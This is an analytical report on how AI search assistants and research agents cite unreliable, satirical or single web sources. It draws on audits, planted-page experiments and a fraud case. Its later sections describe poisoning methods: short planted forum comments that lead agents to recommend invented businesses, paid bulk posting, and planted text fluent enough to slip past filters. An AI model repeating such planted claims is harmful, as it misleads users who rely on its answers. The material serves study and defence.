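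Repetition overrode these preferences. When the researchers included a social media user's table twice under the same username, all the models favoured it over the government's version, and the answer probabilities shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. When two different users gave the same information, the shift was 34 points. But when the researchers listed both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of independent sources.

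An assistant could reduce the effect of repetition by removing duplicates before the model reads them, though paraphrases would remain. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped a little. Schuster and colleagues had more success training one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government source competed with a social media user.

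The models also rarely used the option "Can't be answered", although it was the best response when two equally plausible tables without sources conflicted. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only one went above 50%.

A model's stated trust in a source doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one type of source as more credible and then favoured the other when answering questions. Wan and colleagues had similarly found that the passages models rated as convincing were not the ones that tended to determine their answers.

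Instructions to think about reliability have had modest effects elsewhere. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a trial in which a model assessed how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers, and its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that a model's confidence didn't properly reflect the unreliability of the evidence it had received, so an assistant that sounds confident may be relying on a poor page.

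### Preferences for familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models, especially large ones, also have strong preferences among real brands and publishers, and that different models tend to share them. This makes asking a second assistant less useful, because it may well choose the same source for the same reason.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much such preferences can harm users. Twelve models searched for products, hotels or academic papers that met a list of requirements. When the better item came from a source the model disfavored, and an item that met one fewer requirement came from a source it favored, the models chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, they almost never did.

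Hiding the source weakened the preference, and putting a preferred source's name on an item made models choose that item more often. So the name itself affected their choices, apart from any real difference in quality. Song and colleagues suggest that models rely on preconceptions about a source when information about the item is missing. They found that supplying this information reduced the preference, but for an obscure question there may be none to supply.

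A preference for well-known sources is still useful if those sources are more accurate. But reliability and fame often go together, so it is hard to tell which one a model responds to. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by using real websites whose reliability and popularity vary separately. Comparing a popular gossip site with a little-known but careful specialist site tests judgement better than comparing a government agency with a random username.

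### What simulated sources can and cannot show

Researchers invent sources so that they know the truth and can change one thing at a time. Schuster and colleagues could separate repetition from true agreement only because they controlled every word in the tables. Hwang and colleagues could compare RA-RAG with a vote that used the true reliabilities, which nobody knows for real websites. A method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on the web.

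Success is harder to interpret, because the designers also decide how sources go wrong. The RA-RAG simulation spread false answers at random over nine options, whereas a popular misconception or a much-copied joke would concentrate the errors on one answer. The simulation also kept each source's reliability constant across questions, so sources were no more likely to be wrong on rare questions than on common ones. It therefore omitted the selection effect that makes a lone page on an absurd topic risky.

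Single-source queries were almost absent too. With nine sources that each cover 60% of the questions, the chance that exactly one of them covers a given question is

9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.35%

or about one question in 280. In the Wikipedia data on city populations, more than four fifths of the facts had only one claim each. An average over the simulated questions would hardly change if RA-RAG got every single-source query wrong.

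The invented material is also neater than real text. Schuster and colleagues used equally plausible tables to remove the effects of style and prior knowledge, and they note that topic and expertise can overturn a general ranking of sources. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, although models usually rank newspapers above individuals. The false documents in the RA-RAG and ReliableRAG tests were written to mislead, and neither test included jokes.

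Using real sources brings back these complications, but researchers can score a source only on claims that someone has checked. Fact-checkers mostly examine widely heard statements, such as those of the two politicians in the RA-RAG study. Even for the X account, the researchers had to consult fact-checking sites. Nobody has checked most of the claims on an obscure page, so these tests seldom include them.

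## Audits of assistants in public use

Auditors ask questions of an assistant that the public already uses and that searches the real web, then check its answers. They can't control what the assistant finds and, as in the tests with real sources, they need questions whose answers somebody can check.

### News questions from 22 broadcasters

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit by journalists, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact. Some broadcasters added their own questions, which brought the total to 3,113 answers.

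| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total. Without it, the averages would be about 34% and 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained phrases such as "according to Radio France" that the journalists found wrong or impossible to verify.

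The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request that most users don't make, to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini complied only by naming the broadcaster, without finding a page.

An answer with a sourcing problem can still be correct. About 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, and the rate was similar for all four assistants, at 18% to 22%.

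The BBC had run a smaller version of the study on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months, although the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

### A comedy segment as evidence

On 4 June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether a gesture Elon Musk made at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration was a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that Musk had "allegedly" given one, citing a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". It quoted the segment as saying that Musk had "quite an erection in his right arm" and that this was "very explicit".

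The segment is satire, and the line about Musk's arm is a lewd pun. Gemini named the programme but didn't say it was comedy, so a reader unfamiliar with it would have taken the pun for a news report. Gemini also added words to one of the quotations. Its link for the segment led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information.

The rest of the answer was also hard to check. Gemini cited a Wikipedia page, without linking to it, for a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article.

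The journalist who rated the answer called the use of satire a "big problem", partly because Gemini had presented a joke as information under Radio France's name. The joke was a comedian's pun, which is not evidence about the gesture either way.

A credibility label for the publisher would have made this error more likely, because the joke, unlike the rocks article on ResFrac's website, was on the channel of its original publisher, which is a reliable source of news. The system would have needed a label for the programme instead. The gesture had received wide coverage, so this was not a data void, though the request for Radio France sources may have narrowed the search.

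The broadcasters found similar cases. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity took part of its answer from a satirical column. It repeated the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility, without marking it as a joke. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread to explain why East Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that the assistants presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differed in credibility.

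Google's changes of May 2024 didn't stop AI Overviews from presenting jokes as true. In February 2025, one cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors. These cases are individual examples, and the EBU and BBC didn't count the answers that relied on satire, so their study shows that it happens but not how often.

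### Assistants that almost always answer

The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in that round, so the fall mostly reflects a change in one product, but the current rate is low for all four. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini, when asked a question nobody could yet answer, gave an explanation instead of saying "we don't know".

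When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked about Musk's gesture, Perplexity found nothing on the subject at the website 1tv.ge. It treated this lack of coverage as a denial and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not used the salute.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, compared ten chatbots' responses in August 2024 and August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The share of prompts they failed to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

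The remaining responses rejected the false claim, and their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%. If the chatbots had started answering every prompt without becoming less accurate, the overall share of false responses would still have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the actual increase.

These figures don't describe ordinary use. Euronews (2025) explains that NewsGuard takes ten false claims and words each as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around safeguards. The claims also change from round to round, and the results move with them:

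| Round | Repeated a false claim | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |

The June figures come from 330 responses by 11 chatbots (NewsGuard, 2025), and the July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). A comparison between August 2024 and July 2025 would have shown almost no increase in false claims. Non-responses declined much more consistently. In January 2026 the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), so the rate had not kept climbing.

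The EBU doesn't seem to have published a second international round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still uses the October 2025 figures. Other organisations ran news audits in 2026, with somewhat better results.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. An assistant's safeguards may therefore depend on the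 product as well as the model behind it.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the most sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses included giving outdated facts and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

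### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI Overviews using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and another 4,326 in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's republished copy of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. It also reports that the share of correct answers with links that didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

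Facebook was the second most cited of the 5,380 sources and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 5% of its accurate answers and 7% of its inaccurate ones. This difference is too small to show that Facebook caused many errors.

Google wrongly gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum. It linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened in May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. With such thin coverage, a vote among the three linked pages could not have recovered that date with any confidence.

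The increase in unsupported answers rests on less data than the full 4,326 searches. In the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the figures of 37% and 56% match those from a comparison of just 158 questions for which Oumi could collect usable overviews and citations in both rounds. In that comparison, they are shares of all overviews, not just correct ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%.

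With 158 questions, chance could shift the 19-point rise by about 11 points in either direction, so the rise is probably real for these questions, but its size is uncertain. Oumi also had a larger sample of 1,609 questions from the second round, in which 57% of the correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

Google objected that the study "has serious holes". A spokesperson told The Deep View, for its article *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and didn't reflect what people search for.

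Errors in the benchmark's answers could distort the accuracy figures, but they don't affect whether a linked page supports a claim. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version. The objection to AI grading is stronger. Oumi checked its grader by hand and found few mistakes, but one of those checks covered only 25 overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such graders, so it has a commercial interest in the result, as Google does.

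The complaint about unrealistic questions is the strongest of the three. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and intended them for models without web access. A 9% error rate on such questions can't be applied to all Google searches, as the newspaper did when it reported tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure also assumes that every search produces an overview.

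### One claim in nine

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 55,393 trending American queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and ran each one through Google. Only 13.7% of the queries produced an overview, but 65% of those phrased as questions did.

A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Human annotators confirmed 98 of 100 sampled classifications.

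Xu and colleagues' pipeline couldn't read pages on Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms, so it counted a claim as unsupported if the claim came only from such a page. They estimate that the true rate of unsupported claims could be as low as 5.3% if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them.

Oumi's figure for unsupported claims was three times as high, and a third audit found a higher one still. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and got overviews for 96% of them.

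| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches | Health conversations |
| Overviews | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Text that the program checked | The linked passages only | Every cited page, except on social platforms | Pages cited for the statement |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% | 43% |

The audits checked claims against different text, which probably explains much of the gap. A claim that appears on a cited page but outside the text Oumi checked fails Oumi's test and passes the one used by Xu and colleagues. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at statements with a citation, which left out the 21% of all statements that were factual claims without one.

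The results also depend on the checking program. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of Oumi's grader and compared it with human judgements of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support that the program had missed. The 43% already includes a correction for such mistakes.

The two audits also used different questions. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, but from only 74 overviews of trending searches. The health questions in the other audit had a median length of 31 words and often described a patient's situation in detail, so a single page was less likely to cover everything in the answer.

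The share of fully supported answers is a poor way to compare audits because longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim. The share was 42% for Xu and colleagues and 43% among Oumi's correct answers, although their support rates for individual claims were very different. The overviews contained about 13 claims each in Xu and colleagues' study and about three in Oumi's. If 11% of claims lacked support and errors were independent, 70% of three-claim answers would be fully supported, but only 22% of 13-claim answers.

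Agnoli and colleagues assessed accuracy, which none of these rates measures, by having a language model grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported its statements. Where the doctors had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22% of the overviews made it.

In the trending searches, 56% of the roughly 7,500 websites that Google cited appeared only once in 40 days. The credibility scores that Xu and colleagues used covered just 60% of the citations. A system would therefore have to judge many of these websites without a rating, and could learn little about them from their appearances in popular searches.

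User-generated platforms supplied 14% of the citations in overviews, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of results, and Reddit supplied under 1%. This fits Google's stated policy of limiting such content. Reddit's higher rank in Oumi's test suggests that Google uses forums more for obscure questions, but the two studies counted different things.

### Whether these samples could reveal a joke or a data void

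If an overview again recommended eating rocks and cited ResFrac's page, the method Xu and colleagues used would record the claim as supported. The same method would probably reject the glue advice, but only because it can't read Reddit. Oumi's grader would accept the glue advice if Google linked to the Reddit comment itself.

Journalists can recognise satire, as the one at Radio France did, but their rating form had no separate category for it. A joke therefore counted as a problem with sourcing or with separating opinion from fact, as did many ordinary mistakes.

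Rare failures may also be missing from the sample. If one overview in 10,000 repeated a joke as fact, a sample of 7,583 overviews would have a 47% chance of containing none. Google serves so many overviews that even this rate would produce many false answers.

The choice of questions makes such failures even rarer. The broadcasters asked about major news, such as whether Turkey is in the European Union. SimpleQA includes more obscure facts, but each needs an established answer so that a grader can mark it. Trending searches are popular by definition, and half of those in the sample were about sport. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to less common queries. The typical overview in their sample cited eight pages, and a few single-source queries would hardly change the average, as in the RA-RAG simulation.

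Breaking news comes closest to a data void in these studies, because false claims can spread before reliable reports appear. The broadcasters found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. But many reports on the earthquake were available by the time the broadcasters asked. The assistants had trouble choosing the latest figure, which is a different problem from having one page and no way to check it.

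An audit of rare questions would have to choose ones that few web pages cover and establish the answers another way, such as by asking specialists. It would also have to trace the cited pages to their origins, since an overview with eight links may still depend on one source. Testing with planted pages is easier, because the person who invents a claim already knows that it is false and where it came from.

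## Planted pages and reported frauds

If an assistant repeats an invented fact that appeared nowhere else, the fact must have come from the planted page or from a page that repeated it. But testers usually pick topics where they expect to succeed, so their experiments show what can happen when a false page has little competition, not how often an ordinary question leads to one.

### The hot dog championship

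In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He claimed that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and ranked the best of them, with himself first. The others were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to be named. He cited the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which never took place. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write.

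Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Newser specifies Google's Gemini chatbot, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT, and reports that only Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Claude may have recognised the joke, or its search may never have returned the page. If the page was never returned, the result is little evidence of how Claude would handle the next hoax.

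This case resembles the rocks query, except that Germain filled the data void on purpose. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google showed a flat line for search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Nobody had a reason to publish a serious ranking, so the selection effect was about as strong as it can be.

None of the usual methods would have helped much. Truth discovery had no second source to compare. A sarcasm detector would have had to classify a plainly worded ranking as absurd. Credibility modelling might have made the error more likely, because the author really was a BBC technology journalist writing about technology journalists, presumably with a good record on that subject.

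Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. They had not finished fixing it by the time of his interview. He had also published a page about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the topic, Google returned an overview in which several police officers had gained attention for it, including Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly kept three hoops going while managing traffic.

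Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the hot dog experiment by publishing a rival article that put her in first place, apparently after a later contest in Paris. The assistant still named Germain as champion, though he couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT. He thinks the main reason was that several blog posts and his own BBC article had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, debunking the claim helped keep it in the assistant's answers, much as Business Insider's report on the glue answer was later cited as a source for that answer. Notopoulos's page also had to compete with existing pages on the topic, which Germain's had not.

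The hot dog ranking imitates a common form of advertising. Germain cites a study which found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product in a category, about 44% of the time it cited a company's blog post that ranked the company's own product first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online.

### Papers that said they were fake

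A page can also state outright that it is invented and still end up in an answer. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in preprints (papers not yet reviewed). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists some of the clues she left. The authors belonged to a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the methods section says, "This entire paper is made up."

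NDTV reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeated the condition as real. One possible explanation is that they may have retrieved a snippet that defined the disease but left out the sentence from the methods section. Researchers at an Indian medical institute made the same mistake and cited the preprints in an article in the journal Cureus, which created a second page with the same origin. A system that scores websites by type would give that article its highest rating because it is peer-reviewed.

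The chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment, whereas publicity seems to have strengthened the hot dog claim. News reports about a hoax can fill a data void with accurate information, as long as the assistant treats them as denials.

Assistants can sometimes recognise a joke of this kind. The Decoder describes a parody paper on mitochondria that mentions "Kyloren syndrome", after the Star Wars character Kylo Ren. Google's overview presented the syndrome as medical fact. ChatGPT's search attributed the term to a parody, and Perplexity discussed Kylo Ren's psychological problems without citing the paper. ChatGPT's answer is the most useful of the three because it tells the user what the source is.

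### An invented concept and ten search tools

These cases involve one or two topics each. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by a team at Fudan University in China. In April 2026 the team published 27 articles on nine websites that AI search tools often cite and where ordinary users can post. The articles covered three topics: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an existing debate about technology. The team then asked ten AI search tools questions about each topic every day for a week.

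Each article contained distinctive details, such as made-up figures, that had not appeared in any earlier answer. If a detail turned up later, the team could trace it to their articles. The table counts each tool's answers only from the day it first cited one of the articles on that topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
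| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages exclude tools that never cited an article and, for the other tools, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week, 17.5% of all 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted detail. If the answers were split evenly among the topics, about 39% of those on the invented concept cited an article, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

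Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four of the tools that mainly serve the English-language web cited the concept, while the other topics "mostly didn't land". After the first citation, planted details appeared in 17 of Grok's 32 answers, two of ChatGPT's 20, two of the 33 from Google's AI search and none of Perplexity's 35. Perplexity still cited the articles in more than a third of its answers. A citation is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has adopted a page's claims. The absence of planted details doesn't show that the assistant rejected those claims either, since it could have described the concept in general terms.

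The concept most likely succeeded because only the planted articles could answer the questions about it. The first questions were about its definition, which no other page had. The debate already had plenty of pages on both sides, so it could be answered without the new articles. The product's result is harder to explain, because the product was as new to the web as the concept. But the questions about it were ones a shopper would ask, such as what would suit a particular need and whether to buy it, and pages about real products could help answer those. If this explanation is right, the result depends on how many pages can answer the question, and there may be many even when the planted name is unique.

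Liu and colleagues warn that they can't isolate one cause, because the topics differed in novelty, competition and type of question. A second experiment shows that the first product was not typical. The researchers invented ten more topics, including products, places, foods and entertainment, and published only three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or planted detail, and on average about five of the ten tools cited a topic. Of all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% contained a planted detail. The first experiment, in which one topic succeeded and two mostly failed, therefore understates how often tools cite or repeat invented material.

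Where the pages appeared also made a difference. For each of five little-known travel topics, the team published two matched articles with conflicting claims, one on a website that the tools often cited and one on a website that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited website appeared in answers sooner every time. On a self-hosted blog, even 40 posts produced no citation within a week, whereas a single article on Germain's personal site was cited in a day. The comparison isn't exact, since Germain's site was older and his topic had no competition, while each blog post had a rival on a better-known website, but it suggests that Germain's speed was partly due to luck or reputation.

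Deleting a false page doesn't immediately remove its claims from assistants' answers. The team deleted the 27 articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the test ended four days later.

The team also paid a marketing company $14 to publicise an invented research method. The company published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it does show a weakness in judging accounts by their history, because the company used established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. A system that distrusts new accounts would not have flagged these for their age, and it could have counted the 13 posts, spread across five websites, as 13 separate sources.

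### One comment among many pages

A false claim can succeed even on a topic that other pages cover, as long as none of them contradicts it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using research agents, programs that break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The study became widely known in June 2026 through 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

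The researchers used three open systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and 176 questions on 11 topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Their software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the search result for one popular forum page before the agent received it, so they posted nothing online. If a search didn't return that page, the agent received unaltered results.

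| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, if the page was returned | Report named the invention, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but its table shows that this range covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. The overall range is 22% to 37%.

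In one example, an agent looked for Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Its report listed real restaurants along with an invented one, Sol Azteca, as "highly recommended". A weighted vote wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because pages praising other restaurants didn't contradict the comment about Sol Azteca. Many sources covered the topic, but only one supported the claim that Sol Azteca was a good restaurant. Counting sources for each claim, and not just for each question, would have revealed this.

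The planted text didn't need to be prominent. In one test, the researchers gave the agents full Reddit threads with a longer planted text, about 130 words, at the end. That text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the thread appeared.

Success also varied by topic. With the short text, the reports named an invented alternative to the roadside assistance company AAA in 45% to 100% of the runs in which the page appeared, but they named an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30% of such runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was more sceptical of unfamiliar cryptocurrencies. This fits the idea that prior knowledge can offset a single source, though some of these percentages come from only a few runs.

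After early publicity about the study, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements realised that people were already targeting the forum and changed their practices. The researchers then ran 460 questions based on posts in such forums and added a recommendation for a nonexistent compound to the results. The search returned the altered text in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound. The paper describes these as recommendations, but the test only checked for the name, so a report that advised against the compound would also have counted.

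404 Media's report connects the findings with the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the researchers didn't run the attack on either company's systems, because that would have required posting false content on the public web. They did check the pages cited by the companies' research agents, and found that user-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three out of 748). The two products may therefore differ a good deal in how exposed they are to the attack. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and a current one might treat an unsupported recommendation with more caution.

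The study's two factors can be extended to show what is missing from all these experiments:

chance of a planted claim in an answer = chance that someone has planted one × chance that the search returns it × chance that the answer repeats it

An experimenter who plants the text sets the first factor to 1. If one question in 1,000 had a planted comment outside the experiment, Co-STORM's overall rate of 31% would mean about three affected answers in 10,000. Nobody knows the true share, but it must be much higher for questions about supplements and antivirus software than for most others. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where manipulation is profitable and forum advice is common, and they state that their questions don't represent web searches in general.

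They also tested some defences. Blocking user-generated sites stops the attack, but the paper says it makes the reports worse, and Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* repeats that conclusion. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the researchers argue that the score doesn't capture what first-hand advice contributes. Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted text was more fluent than real comments. Even a filter that flagged fluent text instead would have picked the planted snippet over a real one only about two thirds of the time.

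According to Tom's Guide, Reddit responded that it had spent two decades fighting spam and coordinated manipulation and had recently begun asking suspicious automated accounts for verification. Verification could reduce the first factor in the formula, but it wouldn't affect a real person who writes one false comment.

### The man who said he played for the 49ers

In August 2026 federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon alleges in *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026) that one of them, aged 35, met women through dating apps and often claimed to play American football for the San Francisco 49ers, and that the other, aged 18, posed as his financial adviser. Prosecutors say the pair persuaded women in four states to put money into investments that didn't exist, and showed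 them false account balances. Investigators have identified 26 victims and about $1.3 million in payments. The law presumes both men innocent unless a court finds them guilty.

The announcement doesn't mention AI, but *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document that does. According to the document, some victims became suspicious and looked the man up online, and because of his false posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. *The San Francisco 49ers NFL Player Hoax* (2026) adds that investigators searched for his name in January and some of the results repeated the claim.

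He also allegedly used such an answer as evidence. Revolt reports that the Los Angeles Times reviewed an Instagram story in which he displayed an AI overview calling him a San Francisco receiver. He then said, "That's not me, that's Google."

The court document doesn't fully support Harrison Dupré's headline. It doesn't distinguish AI answers from ordinary search results or give the number of victims who saw either, and it is unclear whether any victim paid because of an AI answer. Prosecutors say the scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before the general release of AI Overviews, so it can't have depended on them at first. The quoted passages also don't show that the defendant wrote his posts with AI in mind. He may have meant them only for the women who read them.

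Even so, this is the clearest reported example of how a single-source answer can mislead someone trying to be careful. The women had heard the claim from the man himself and went looking for independent confirmation. A system could count his posts on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as three sources, though all three accounts were his. An AI answer based on those posts would only repeat his claim to the women without naming him as the source.

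Better evidence was available here than in the hot dog case. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to an FBI affidavit, representatives of the league and the team told investigators that neither had ever employed the man. The public couldn't see those statements, but NFL teams publish their rosters. Omissions usually prove little, and Perplexity was wrong to treat a Georgian website's failure to mention Elon Musk's gesture as a denial. But a roster is supposed to list every player, so the missing name would have given an assistant good grounds to doubt the man's story even if no web page contradicted it.

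## What overseers can detect and require

Developers are best placed to measure how often an assistant repeats to ordinary users a false claim found on only one page, because they can see what people ask and which pages the assistant read. Outside auditors have to write or borrow questions, regulators mostly depend on what companies and auditors tell them, and users see one answer at a time.

### Why a random test finds so few cases

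Suppose an assistant answers one query in 2,000 from a single unreliable page. Each round of Oumi's test of AI Overviews used 4,326 queries. A random test of that size would contain about two of these answers on average and would have an 11% chance of containing none.

Even if the test included both, they would hardly affect the average. An assistant with 91% accuracy would get about 389 of the 4,326 queries wrong. Fixing only the two errors that came from unreliable lone pages would raise its accuracy from 91.00% to 91.05%, so a team trying to raise the average would sensibly work on something else.

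A test with no failures also proves less than it may seem to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random queries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no failures in n queries can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 4,326 queries, that limit is about one in 1,442. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 queries without a failure, and even at that rate a service with a million daily queries would give 500 bad answers a day.

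This calculation assumes that the auditor draws queries at random from real use. Outside auditors usually can't, so their results apply only to the queries they chose.

### Sampling by number of sources

A better test groups queries by the number of independent sources behind each answer, then samples each group separately, a method called stratified sampling. The table shows two ways to choose 4,000 queries, using invented rates.

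| Independent sources | Share of all queries | False answers caused by a bad source | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 10% | 20 | 2,000 |
| Two to four | 9.5% | 0.1% | 380 | 1,000 |
| Five or more | 90% | 0.001% | 3,600 | 1,000 |

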